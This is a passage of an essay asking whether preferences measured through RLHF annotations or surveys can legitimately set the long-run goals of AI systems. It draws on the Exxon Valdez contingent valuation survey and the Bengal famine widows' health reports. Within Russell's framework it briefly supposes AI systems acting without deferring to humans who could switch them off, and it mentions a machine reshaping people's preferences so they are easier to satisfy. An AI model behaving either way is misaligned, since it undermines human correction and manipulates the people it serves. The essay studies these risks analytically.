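# Can preferences measured from people today legitimately set the long-run goals of AI systems?

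## Measured preferences and long-run goals

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with human values. Values are hard to write down, so developers mostly work with records of which of two answers a person picks, how a person rates an output, or whether a user presses the thumbs-up button. Measured preferences are preferences inferred from such records. Economists, who have measured preferences for much longer, distinguish stated preferences (what people say they want) from revealed preferences (what an observer infers from their choices).

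Most training on measured preferences prepares AI systems for short tasks, such as answering a question or fixing a piece of code. Some researchers have considered using the same kind of data to set a long-run goal, meaning an objective that keeps guiding a system after the people measured may have changed their minds or died. Could such a goal have any authority over the people who live with it later?

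Legitimacy is the right of a goal or procedure to bind the people it affects. It is separate from both correctness and popularity. A town council may have the right to choose a road's route even if it picks the worse one, and an engineer who knows the better route still has no right to build it without permission. A general who seizes power may be well liked and still have no right to rule. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue that where reasonable people disagree about morals, learning from human feedback gives a system's controversial outputs neither enough epistemic justification (good grounds for thinking them right) nor political legitimacy.

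### From comparisons to a training target

The best-known method of training on measured preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use it for tasks like writing poetry, where there is no correct answer for a program to check, as there is for a sum. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert points out that people find it far easier to judge between two poems than to write a good one.

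To measure preferences, developers start by having a model produce two responses to the same prompt. An annotator, a person whom the developer pays or recruits, says which is better, usually with pages of written instructions to consult. Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used an eight-point scale with no neutral middle, so annotators had to favor one response, while the public comparison site Arena lets people call a tie. Developers then usually discard how strongly the annotator preferred a response and keep only the pair, with one response marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". Lambert estimates that a typical contract for such data costs about $500,000 and that much of the first batches is wasted.

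Next, the developer fits a reward model. This is a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward. The link between rewards and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For two responses A and B with rewards r(A) and r(B), it gives the probability that a person prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

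If two responses have equal rewards, the model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. With a reward gap of 1, the higher-reward response has a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%, and with a gap of 2, about 88%. Fitting adjusts the model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The usual penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the chosen response. With a gap of 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose the higher-reward response and 1.31 if not, so a model that is often confidently wrong gets a high total penalty.

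The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so adding 100 to every reward leaves every prediction unchanged. The scale therefore has no point above which a response counts as good. A high reward means that a response is likely to be preferred to the alternatives, which may all be bad. The 73% could mean that every annotator wavers and chooses A about three times in four, or that 73% of annotators firmly prefer A and 27% firmly prefer B. The difference hardly matters for a choice of tone, but on a moral question the second case is a disagreement, and a developer who trains on the resulting number settles it in favour of the majority.

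In the last stage of training, the system generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. The reward model replaces the annotators, who need not see any of these responses. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and train the system on the pairs of responses that annotators compared. These methods still rely on the assumption that a reward function can represent what people prefer.

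In Lambert's account, the single number used to represent preferences in RLHF has to combine helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length with the effects of the annotator's culture and the screen design. The theoretical justification for using a single number is a 1947 theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If a person's preferences are complete (any two options can be ranked), transitive, continuous and independent of irrelevant mixtures, a single utility function represents them. Lambert thinks essentially none of these conditions holds in RLHF.

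What annotators report also differs from what they want. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that annotators typically answer a narrow question, such as how well a response follows the instructions. They are judging how good something is of its kind. An annotator who marks one summary as clearer than another has told the developer very little about how she wants her own life to go and nothing about how she wants the world to go.

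### Bounded tasks and ambitious value learning

A reward model for short answers is therefore very different from a goal for the next century. In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an essay on the website Arbital, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes a range of value learning from narrow to ambitious. At the narrow end, an AI system learns what a person is trying to do now, such as book an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone or fix one bug without adding others. At the ambitious end, it learns the person's preferences over very long-term outcomes well enough to keep pursuing them if the person died tomorrow. Over months and years, such a system might act quite differently from how the person would have acted, because doing so serves the long-term outcome better.

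Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, defines the ambitious end more exactly in *What is ambitious value learning?*. The developer learns an explicit utility function from human behaviour, and the AI system then maximises it. This is attractive because a system that only imitates people can at best match them, whereas one that maximises what they care about could achieve more of it than they could themselves. To set aside practical obstacles, Shah allows the developer unlimited computing power and any data, including observations of a person placed in simulated worlds with false memories of their life.

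A reader pointed out in the discussion below the essay that, even with that allowance, the simulated lives would never yield one consistent function, because someone given different life experiences becomes a different person with different values. Shah suggested starting from the person as they are now and counting everything up to that moment as part of them. This gives a definite answer, but the answer depends on the date, and a participant in the same discussion allowed that some people would find the starting point arbitrary. Someone who ran the procedure on the same person ten years earlier might have obtained a different function and had as much reason to call it the true one. Shah himself thought ambitious value learning was probably the wrong thing to aim for.

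Christiano also doubts that there is a unified "what I want" for a machine to find in many of these cases. He would rather see how far the narrow approach can go. A system could learn fairly robust aims that people already have, such as staying in effective control of their machines and better understanding what they want, and it could keep asking as circumstances change. People would then work out their long-run goals for themselves, with help. But Christiano acknowledges that a sufficiently capable machine will make much better long-term plans than people can, and that people will want to use them, including plans nobody would have thought of. "Do what this person is trying to do" will then give little guidance.

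Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly conclude that reward learning suits only systems with a local scope. When people buy groceries, they know roughly how to trade quality against cost, and a single reward can represent that trade-off. A general assistant that works with someone for years across many parts of life has no such settled trade-off to learn. If they are right, a developer can't set a long-run goal by collecting more of the same preference comparisons.

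### The four theses of preferentism

The assumption that would carry a developer from comparisons to goals has a name. Preferentism is the view that AI systems should be aligned by satisfying human preferences, whether one person's or many people's together. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues break it into four theses:

1. Rational choice theory as a descriptive framework. People act, approximately, so as to satisfy their preferences as far as possible, and a utility or reward function can represent those preferences.
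2. Expected utility theory as a normative standard. To be rational is to maximise expected utility, and designers should build and analyse AI systems by that standard.
3. Single-principal alignment as preference matching. An AI system that serves one person should act so as to satisfy that person's preferences to the greatest extent.
4. Multi-principal alignment as preference aggregation. An AI system that serves many people should do the same for their preferences in aggregate.

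Preferentism has been described as a cluster of views, and most approaches to alignment assume at least two of them. The description still fits. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) calls preferentism the dominant technical paradigm and adds that current fine-tuning methods for language models treat preferences as if they were uniform and unchanging.

The descriptive thesis does not require people to choose perfectly. The standard model in machine learning, Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of a choice proportional to e raised to β times its expected utility. When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, the person picks the best option more reliably. With two options and β set to 1, the model reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula, so anyone who fits a reward model in the usual way assumes that people make mistakes at random, and fewer of them when more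 is at stake. But psychologists have found many mistakes that are not random, and behaviour alone can't show which choices were mistakes. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that even favouring simpler models does not rule out absurd interpretations, such as that people are trying to get the opposite of what they want.

The thesis about aggregation has a formal argument behind it, from the economist John Harsanyi's theorem of 1955. Suppose that the AI system obeys the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and that every person does too. Suppose also that whenever everyone prefers one outcome to another, the system prefers it as well. Then the system's utility function must be a weighted sum of the individual ones:

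U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The weights stay fixed whatever the outcome, and Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal. But Harsanyi's result takes the list of people from 1 to n as given. Someone who will be born in 2100 has a term in the sum only if a designer adds one, and no annotator can supply that term. The theses also leave open whether a system should satisfy the preferences people had when the developer collected the data or those they have when the system acts.

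### Russell's version: a machine that stays uncertain

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, agrees that human preferences are the right target but objects to fixing them in advance. In what he calls the standard model of AI, designers specify an objective and the machine pursues it, which goes badly if they left something out. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he proposes three principles instead. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible; it starts out uncertain what those preferences are; and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

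In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) defines preferences and behaviour broadly. Preferences range over complete futures, and behaviour includes requests, permissions, inaction and even social structures. His formal model is an assistance game, in which a person and a robot act together. The robot has to maximise the person's payoffs, but only the person knows what they are. The robot starts with a probability distribution over what the person might want and updates it as it watches and interacts with them. Unlike in ordinary training, the system keeps receiving information about preferences while it runs.

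The approach is appealing because a robot that is uncertain in this way has a reason to let people switch it off. In an invented example, a robot considers an action that is worth +10 to its user with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If the robot proposes the action and the user blocks it only when it is bad, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6, which is 4 more than acting at once. The gain depends on the robot's uncertainty, since a robot already sure of the +10 would gain nothing by asking. It also depends on the user's judgment, and with these numbers deferring is worse than acting at once if the user is wrong more than 40% of the time. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) builds on the same framework and argues that safety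 requires not only uncertainty but also incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of options unranked.

Russell's version of preferentism is by far the most attractive for setting long-run goals, because it doesn't require treating a fixed dataset as the will of humanity, and people can correct the machine as they go. But Russell acknowledges that preferences still change with experience, and he asks which human the machine should try to help: "H2022, H2035, or some time-averaged H?" The basic assistance game has one set of payoffs, which the robot gradually discovers. A person who wanted one thing at thirty and another at fifty has had two, and even perfect information about both might not settle which the machine should serve. Russell also worries that a machine could gradually change people's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy.

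### The case for present preferences

Even so, there is a good case for starting from what people now want, partly out of respect for them. Russell writes that people are entitled to pursue their own objectives and machines are not, and asks, "whose would we pursue, if not our own?" Setting aside what an adult wants because an expert thinks it mistaken treats her as a child. Democracies count votes without asking how voters formed their opinions. Something shaped every preference, including those of critics who object that advertising, upbringing or poverty shaped what people want. If having a cause were enough to disqualify a preference, nobody would have the authority to choose anything. These critics need to argue that only some histories disqualify a preference, and say which.

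People also know a great deal about their own lives that no designer can look up, such as which pain is bearable and which job is worth the commute. This is one reason economists use preference satisfaction as a proxy for welfare, a practice that Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, identifies as a foundation of alignment methods. Li also reports the standard objections that misinformed people want things that do them no good, and that people in constrained circumstances may come to want less. A defender can grant both and still question whether anyone else would guess better what is good for them. The defence is weaker on questions far removed from people's own lives. A nurse knows her own ward better than any AI company does, but she has no similar advantage on what kinds of creatures should matter morally, or how large a future population should be. Christiano lists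 questions of this sort among those that the ambitious approach would have to answer.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the interviewer Tucker Carlson in September 2025 that he did not want to impose his own beliefs on ChatGPT and hoped it would reflect a "weighted average of humanity's moral view". Fortune (2025) reported that philosophers and ethicists had advised on the code of behaviour OpenAI adds to its models, but that Altman and the board made the final decisions. A developer in that position has an understandable reason to want preferences measured. If a company has to answer to data about what people want, outsiders can judge it on more than its good intentions. But someone has to choose the weights in a weighted average, and outsiders can check the company only if they can see the data. Lambert describes the link from a company's stated rules to its training data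 and then to the system's behaviour as largely unaudited, so at present the measurement may inform developers more than it restrains them.

The argument that I would expect to survive longest, if a defender had to choose one, is that nobody else has a mandate.

The case for using measured preferences is partly that no electorate has chosen an AI company to set long-run goals, future people can't vote, and the alternative to asking living people is usually somebody's theory of the good. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) offers such an alternative. It argues that human preferences, even coherent and locally legitimate ones, often drive societies towards dysfunction, and that developers should commit to a fixed floor, with competence as the objective and factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness as limits. Pluralism would apply only above that floor. Defenders of measured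 preferences would ask who chose the floor. If people accept it, its legitimacy comes from their acceptance, and if they reject it, its proponents need some other authority to impose it. The two sides may agree about honesty more than they appear to, since a system that misleads people also makes later measurements of their preferences unreliable.

In a 2025 talk at Oxford, *A Matter of Principle?*, Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argued that authority should come instead from principles that result from fair processes and meet a standard of public justification. Such principles might well provide a better mandate than ratings, though living people would still have to run the process.

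These arguments are strongest while the people whose preferences were measured can see what a system does, object to it and change their minds. Each argument needs more support once the goal outlasts those people. Respecting one generation's choices does not obviously justify binding the next generation to them, and the lack of a mandate is as much an objection to a permanent goal as to a developer's private one.

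### Four questions

Whether a particular set of measured preferences can legitimately set the long-run goals of AI systems depends on four things. Most of them came up in public policy disputes well before anyone trained a reward model.

1. Did the measurement capture a preference? A chess player who blunders did not want to lose, though an observer who assumed perfect play would conclude that she did, in Russell's example. Someone who answers a question that she has never considered may put a preference together on the spot, and a different wording might have produced a different one.

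2. Did the preference form in conditions that give it authority? A person can report accurately that she is content with very little because she has never had the chance of more. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference. The measurement is sound in such a case, and the doubt is about what anyone may do with it.

3. Do the people measured have standing to decide for the people affected? Annotators may be few and unlike the users. Users may be unlike the people who never touch the system but live with its effects, and no survey reaches those who are not yet born.

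4. Does the system change what it measures? A system can raise its approval by serving people better or by altering what they approve of. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that a definition of alignment as satisfying expressed preferences can't tell these apart, because the recorded satisfaction may be the same in both.

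## Pricing the Exxon Valdez oil spill by survey

One of those disputes began on 24 March 1989, when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran onto a reef in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound. Fishermen could price their losses because fish are sold in a market. But many Americans who would never go near the Sound also cared about the damage. Economists use the term passive-use value for what a place is worth to people who don't use it, and later that year a federal court ruled that polluters could owe compensation for the loss of that value too.

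Someone in Ohio may be glad that Alaska has sea otters but never buy anything or travel anywhere because of them, so an economist can't infer from her choices what the otters are worth to her. The State of Alaska, which was suing Exxon, paid a team led by the economist Richard Carson and the survey researcher Robert Mitchell to ask people instead. They used contingent valuation, in which interviewers describe a public good in detail and ask people what they would pay for it. The method is called contingent because the answers depend on the description.

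The survey made the claim far larger. Carson's team arrived at a figure of $2.8 billion, while the economist Jerry Hausman, a leading critic of the method, and two colleagues later put the direct loss from missed recreation in the Sound at about $4 million.

### From 1,043 interviews to $2.8 billion

*Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003) describes 18 months of preparation, with six focus groups and four pilot surveys. The researchers then drew about 1,600 homes at random from across the United States and excluded empty homes and households that spoke no English. Of the rest, 75.2% took part, giving 1,043 respondents. *A Contingent Valuation Study of Lost Passive Use Values* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 1992), a report to Alaska's attorney general, says that by chance the sample contained no Alaskan households. That suited a study of passive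 use, but it also meant that the survey's estimate did not include the preferences of the people nearest the spill.

Each interview took about 40 minutes, and interviewers spent almost half of it on maps, photographs and facts. They said that the spill had killed between 75,000 and 150,000 birds, about 580 sea otters and 100 seals, that no bird species faced extinction, and that bird numbers would recover within three to five years. They showed no pictures of oiled birds. Then they described the plan that respondents had to price. They said that without action, another spill just as harmful would hit the Sound within ten years, but that two Coast Guard ships could escort every tanker and make such a spill almost impossible. The oil companies would pay a special tax towards the ships, and each household would pay a one-time tax.

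Interviewers read out some respectable reasons for voting no, such as having more important things to spend the money on. They then named a cost and asked, "would you vote for the program or against it?" The researchers had randomly assigned each home one of four costs.

| One-time cost to the household | For | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 67% | 30% | 3% |
| $30 | 52% | 39% | 9% |
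| $60 | 51% | 44% | 6% |
| $120 | 34% | 59% | 7% |

Everyone then heard a second price, which was higher after a yes and lower after any other answer. If both answers were sincere, someone who accepted $30 and refused $60 had a limit between the two. Carson and colleagues counted "not sure" as no, fitted a curve to these intervals and found a median of $30.30, the price at which half of households would still vote yes. Multiplying this by the country's 90,838,000 English-speaking households gives $2.75 billion, which they reported as $2.8 billion.

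A different statistic would have produced a very different total. The researchers could also calculate a floor for the mean by treating everyone as if they would pay only the lowest amount in their interval:

(0 × 0.286) + (5 × 0.029) + (10 × 0.150) + (30 × 0.157) + (60 × 0.157) + (120 × 0.132) + (250 × 0.088) ≈ $53.60

The last term contributes $22, so about 41% of this mean comes from the 9% of people who would pay more than $250. The median does not depend on how far above $30 anyone would go, and in that respect it resembles an election. The national total is $4.87 billion using the cautious mean and $7.19 billion using the mean of the best-fitting curve. The survey responses do not determine which of these is "what Americans would pay". The researchers chose the median because it was stable and low, following their rule that when in doubt they should choose the option that lowers the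 estimate.

More consequentially, the researchers chose to ask what people would pay to prevent such damage, rather than how much compensation they would demand for it. Compensation was the right question if the public already owned the Sound, which in law the state and federal governments held in trust for "present and future generations of Americans", as Carson and colleagues put it. The researchers asked about payment because respondents tend to find the compensation question implausible, but payment questions usually give a smaller number. In effect, they asked owners to pay to protect their own property, and they could ask only the present generation.

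### The 1993 panel

After Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) had to write rules on damages and decide whether such surveys could count. It consulted a six-member panel co-chaired by the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow. Few of the people involved were new to the subject. Alaska had paid for the survey and Exxon for much of the research against it. Hausman and several other prominent critics testified for oil and chemical companies, as Carson notes in *Contingent Valuation Surveys*. Solow and the panel's survey specialist, Howard Schuman, had both advised Carson's team, although the team took sole responsibility for its work.

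Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993), in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, took seriously the evidence that people overstate in surveys what they would spend. Norwegians who said what they would pay to join an environmental organisation paid significantly less when given the chance to join. In Montana, more people promised money to keep rivers flowing for rare fish than gave it, though the gifts were about as large as the promises. Even for strawberries, a survey overestimated purchases, in some cases by 50%.

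The panel of Arrow and colleagues set strict guidelines. Researchers should draw a random sample, interview people in person if possible, and pose the question as a vote on a tax. They should remind respondents of similar places that remain unharmed, allow them not to answer, ask why they voted as they did, and choose the design that gives the lower estimate. The burden of proof would lie with the researchers. The panel would call a survey unreliable if many people refused to take part, if respondents misunderstood the task or disbelieved the survey's account of recovery, or if their answers varied too little with the size of the damage.

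Carson's team had met most of these standards in advance, but the panel faulted them for not testing how the photographs affected people's answers. The panel also thought that even the best surveys had not yet shown that respondents considered what else they might spend money on. A household might sincerely offer $50 to prevent one spill, but if it also offered $50 for each of a hundred other environmental problems, it would owe another $5,000.

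The panel concluded that a well-conducted survey could be "the starting point of a judicial process", after which each side would argue over how far to trust the number. This is a much more modest role than fixing the damages, since a court should consider the survey's estimate but may reject it.

### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

The panel's requirement about the size of the damage came from experiments with awkward results. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) reported the best known of these in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*. They asked separate groups of respondents from two shopping malls what they would pay to stop migratory birds from dying in oil-filled ponds. One group heard that the measures would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and a third 200,000, roughly the range of deaths in real spills. On average, people offered as much to save 2,000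 birds as to save 200,000. Exxon had hired the team, though one member, Kevin Boyle, later wrote that the company had no influence on the topics they chose.

If that average were $50, it would come to 2.5 cents a bird in the first group and 0.025 cents in the third. People may well care less about each additional bird, but it is odd to care a good deal about the first 2,000 and not at all about the next 198,000. Peter Diamond, Hausman and colleagues similarly found that the amounts people offered to protect wilderness did not differ significantly between areas of 0.7 million, 1 million and 1.3 million acres.

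In 1986 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had already found that people would pay only slightly more to clean up all the lakes in Ontario than those in one region. In 1992 he and Jack Knetsch described a related problem, which they called embedding. What people would pay for a good depended on whether they valued it on its own or as part of a larger category. The two also found that one group's ratings of how morally satisfying it would be to contribute to different causes predicted how much another group would pay. They concluded that respondents were buying moral satisfaction. A person can get much the same satisfaction from helping 2,000 birds as from helping 200,000, which would explain why the amounts people offered hardly changed with the number of birds.

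Defenders reply that researchers in the bird experiment described 2,000 birds as "much less than 1%" of the population and 200,000 as "about 2%", and that many people might reasonably hear both as "a few". They add that economic theory predicts some embedding, because someone who has just agreed to pay for one good has less money left for the next and may need it less. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, concedes that surveys can produce insensitive answers and disputes only how general the result is.

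Carson and colleagues also checked their own data for signs that people would pay more to prevent more damage. Some respondents had assumed that the next spill would do much more damage than the first, and the statistical model predicts that they would pay about 2.4 times as much as similar people who assumed equal damage. Those who thought the ships would not work at all would pay about a sixth as much as those who fully trusted them. These patterns are sensible, but they are weaker evidence than a comparison of separate groups, because every respondent heard about a spill of the same size, and someone who cares deeply about the coast may both expect worse damage and offer more money.

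Later tests have not settled the matter. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, asked Norwegians about Arctic oil spills of four sizes, and their basic analysis gave an ambiguous result. To assess damages, a court needs to know whether the survey before it would have given a smaller figure for a smaller spill, and it hardly matters whether all surveys fail that test. Nobody had checked this for the Alaskan survey.

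### Consumers, citizens and people who object

Some critics think price is the wrong thing to ask about, even if people's answers are perfectly consistent. In *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), the philosopher Mark Sagoff distinguishes what people want as consumers from what they judge to be right as citizens. Few of his students wanted to hike in Mineral King, a wild valley in California, and many would have enjoyed the ski resort Disney planned to build there, but they still thought building it would be wrong. Sagoff regards pricing such a judgement as a category mistake. A judgement rests on reasons that other people can examine, and the amount someone would pay to see it prevail is no evidence that those reasons are good.

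The referendum format seems to answer him, since it asks people to vote, but the researchers then convert the votes into private losses in dollars per household. Resources' *Assessing Damages from the Valdez Oil Spill* acknowledges that people may value a coast they never visit out of stewardship or for the sake of future generations, and adds that economists generally give such values the same standing as those of users. A woman who votes yes because she thinks the country owes its grandchildren a clean coast is making a claim about what everyone ought to do, but the total counts her vote as a private loss of at least $30.

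Elizabeth Anderson goes further in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), arguing that people value different goods in different ways, including use, respect, love and awe, and that a price suits only some of these. A father who refuses to put a price on his daughter means that pricing her is wrong, not that her price is very high. An obvious reply is that courts award money for lost limbs without supposing that the victims would have sold them, and that a government with one budget has to compare coasts with hospitals. Anderson can accept both points and still object to making that comparison by adding up what individuals say they would pay, when citizens could argue about it in public.

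About 18% of respondents said, before anyone asked for their reasons, that Exxon or the oil companies should pay. Interviewers gave a scripted reply, that the companies would pay part of the cost through a tax on their profits, and then asked for a vote. In the statistical model, these respondents would pay about 29% as much as otherwise similar ones. Many researchers delete such refusals as "protest zeros", but Arrow and colleagues warned that deleting enough of them leaves a sample of "specially instructed quasi-experts". Carson's team kept these respondents in the main estimate, which had a median of $30. Adjusting for the protests raised the median to $37.

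Some people refuse to pay because they believe the polluter should. If researchers keep those answers, they count that belief as not caring much about the coast. If they remove them, the estimate describes a public in which nobody holds that belief. Either way, the estimate doesn't reflect what the objectors meant. The Exxon Valdez researchers did at least publish how many people objected and how much difference it made.

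Willingness to pay also depends on ability to pay. In the same model, doubling a household's income raises the predicted amount by about 22%, and white respondents would pay about 50% more than others who matched them on the model's other variables. The effect of income is modest partly because the sums were small, since only 17 respondents agreed to pay more than 1% of their income. Using the median limits the influence of rich households, because each response counts as one vote regardless of the amount offered. But a poor family that votes no because it can't spare $60 is still counted as valuing the Sound at less than $60.

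### Hausman and the defenders

In 1994, Hausman and Diamond thought that having some number from such surveys was no better than having none. In *From Dubious to Hopeless* (2012), Hausman reported that two decades of research had made him more pessimistic. He listed three lasting problems: people overstate what they would pay when they do not have to pay it, demand far more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and give answers that are insensitive to the scope of what they are valuing. He suspected that respondents often have no stable preferences about such goods and invent their answers on the spot, which psychologists would call constructing a preference.

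Carson's side has an answer to each objection. On overstatement, Carson and colleagues argue that a single yes-or-no vote gives people no reason to lie if they believe that the government may act on the result and can make them pay. On the gap between paying and accepting, they point out that economic theory allows a large gap for goods that nobody can buy elsewhere. In *From Hopeless to Curious?* (2013), Timothy Haab and three colleagues accused Hausman of reading the research selectively, particularly on scope, but claimed only that the debate was still open. It still was in 2024, when one of the four, John Whitehead, was arguing with Desvousges and others over adding-up tests, which check whether people would pay as much for two goods together as they would in total for the first and then the second (Whitehead 2024).

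The argument about incentives shows that respondents have no reason to misreport a preference they have, but not that they had one before the interviewer arrived. The best evidence for the defence is stability. Two years later, the University of Chicago's survey organisation put the same questions to a new national sample and got almost identical results, which would be surprising if people were inventing their answers. Hausman could reply that a script that leads one sample to invent an answer will probably lead the next to invent the same one.

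If a court leaves passive use out of the damages, the polluter pays nothing for it. The economist Alan Randall, writing in Choices (1993), pointed out that the case for counting it rested on principle and the case against was purely pragmatic, so surveys would have to perform very poorly to justify leaving it out. Some critics wanted polluters to repair the damage instead of paying for it. Carson's team replied that nobody can bring back thousands of dead birds, and that deciding how much other habitat would make up for them requires knowing what the birds were worth.

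Exxon settled with the state and federal governments for $1 billion, on top of more than $2 billion it had already spent on the response and restoration. The Coast Guard later introduced a programme much like the one in the survey. In 1992 a tanker whose steering had failed came within about 100 feet of the rocks before its escort ship pushed it clear. These events don't show that $30 was the right figure, but the survey brought into the negotiation a real loss that might otherwise have been left out. A defender of measured preferences can fairly ask what other method would have done that.

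### Which criticisms apply to reward models

Much of the case against the Exxon Valdez survey applies whenever experts choose the question, the scale and the rule for adding up the answers, then present the result as what people want. Developers who train reward models do all of this. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* traces the use of preferences in RLHF to the economists' theory of revealed preference. Most of the 94 alignment papers it reviews never define human values and use preferences as a stand-in.

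The objection to experts choosing the question applies fully to AI. By asking what people would pay instead of what they would accept, experts lowered the Alaskan figure before anyone had answered. AI developers make the same kind of decision when they choose whom to ask, or ask which response is more helpful instead of which is more honest. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a Stanford course, gives the example of an AI assistant that learns from academic reviewers. A professor with little teaching writes 800-word reviews, and an overworked postdoc writes 400-word ones. If the developer collects more data from whoever writes more, the assistant learns the professor's style, and the postdoc finds it less useful and gradually stops using it. Carson's team published their questionnaire and data so that opponents could attack them. By Lambert's account, AI developers are some way short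 of that openness.

The objection to a single scale applies with more force to reward models, because a reward has no meaning outside the model, whereas a survey respondent can compare $30 with the price of a dinner or a pair of shoes. The Bradley-Terry formula also assumes that adding a third option never changes the relative odds of choosing between the first two. According to the Stanford course, the model treats any such effect in people's choices as irrational and ignores it. Anderson's point matters little for a choice between two tones of voice, but a great deal when the same number is used to weigh kindness against telling a patient the truth.

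Preference data loses dissent more easily than a survey does. An annotator may think that both responses are wrong, or that no machine should advise on the question, but if the scale has no neutral midpoint, the developer records a preference anyway. The NOAA panel wanted researchers to let people decline to vote and to ask those who voted for their reasons. A pair of responses marked "chosen" and "rejected" doesn't record a reason. Sagoff's complaint still applies even though annotators are hardly consumers, because many of them are making judgements under instructions, and the developer averages those judgements as if they were tastes.

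A version of the scope problem also arises in AI training. The usual method gives every comparison equal weight, so an annotator who prefers a neater sentence counts as much as one who rejects a dangerous dose of medicine. Developers can give important cases more weight, but then they, not the annotators, decide what is important.

The objection about income does not apply to annotation. Annotators pay nothing and usually earn something, so a rich annotator's preference counts no more than a poor one's. The worry that answers are hypothetical is also weaker, at least when the responses are short, because annotators see both responses and don't need to predict what they would do. But unlike naming a price, rating a response doesn't require people to consider what they would give up. Annotators can also have unequal influence if a developer pools all the comparisons, since someone who makes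 5,000 of them then has ten times the influence of someone who makes 500. The Stanford course describes this as weighting by volume and suggests giving each person equal weight instead, though this makes the estimates somewhat less precise.

### Scores for cases nobody considered

Reward models also raise a problem of extrapolation that the Alaskan survey hardly had. Carson's team asked about one programme in one place and reported one number for it. They extrapolated from their sample to other households, and their model could predict what people of different incomes and opinions would pay, from less than $1 to $421. But they did not claim to know what the same people would pay to save a forest in Brazil. Anyone who wanted to know that would have had to run another survey or justify applying this one's results.

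A reward model returns a score for any response to any prompt. Annotators may have compared thousands of answers about cooking, code and homework and none about whether a government should let an AI system run its courts. The model will still score an answer to that question, and the score will look just like one based on hundreds of similar comparisons. Training a system to get high scores makes this problem worse, because the highest-scoring responses may be unlike any that annotators saw. If the reward model overrates some unfamiliar kind of answer, the system will tend to learn to give it.

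The NOAA panel could accept an imperfect estimate because lawyers for both sides would challenge it before anyone had to pay. Developers normally train AI systems on reward scores that nobody has challenged in this way. If a developer used such scores to set a long-run goal, the system would eventually apply them in circumstances that no annotator had imagined. It would also apply them to people who could not be interviewed, just as the later generations for whom Alaska held the Sound in trust could not be.

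## Widows' health reports after the Bengal famine

Critics of the Alaskan survey mostly doubted its question, since few people had ever considered what a distant coastline was worth to them. A survey in India raised a doubt that rewording the question would not remove. In 1944, soon after the Bengal famine of 1943 had killed between two and three million people, the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health asked people in Singur, near Calcutta, about their health. Many of the widowers complained of poor health, but hardly any of the widows did.

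The economist Amartya Sen made the survey famous. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he reported that 48.5% of the widowers said they were ill or in "indifferent" health, against 2.5% of the widows. Nearly all of the gap was in the vaguer category of indifferent health, which 45.6% of widowers and no widows reported. The shares who said they were ill were almost the same, at 2.9% of widowers and 2.5% of widows. To call her health indifferent, a woman has to compare how she feels with how she might expect to feel, and the widows may have expected very little.

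In *Objectivity and Position* (1992), Sen connected the survey to a wider pattern. From a few months after birth until about age 35 or 40, Indian girls and women died at higher rates than boys and men, yet they typically reported no more illness, and sometimes much less. Researchers who asked rural women about inequality between the sexes usually found no strong sense of it. Similarly, among Indian states, Kerala had the longest life expectancy and the most reported illness, while Bihar had very high mortality and little reported illness. Sen argued that people who can read and who see doctors regularly are healthier and also better at noticing what is wrong with them.

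### What the figures can and cannot show

The percentages do not establish that the widows were mistaken about their health. That would require a doctor's findings on the same people, which Sen's lecture does not include. Jensen points to an age gap of about six years between husbands and wives, and to widowers' more frequent remarriage, in *Caste, Culture, and the Status and Well-Being of Widows in India*. Some of the widows may therefore have been fairly young, while the men who were still widowers in 1944 may have been older, or too frail to find another wife. Part of the gap in reported health could have come from a real difference in health.

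It is hard to believe that widows were as healthy as they reported. Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, found that the balance of male and female deaths in 1943 was much the same as in normal times, so the famine had not spared women. Widowhood in India has also tended to bring women poverty, isolation and a higher risk of death, according to *Marital status, widowhood duration, gender and health outcomes*.

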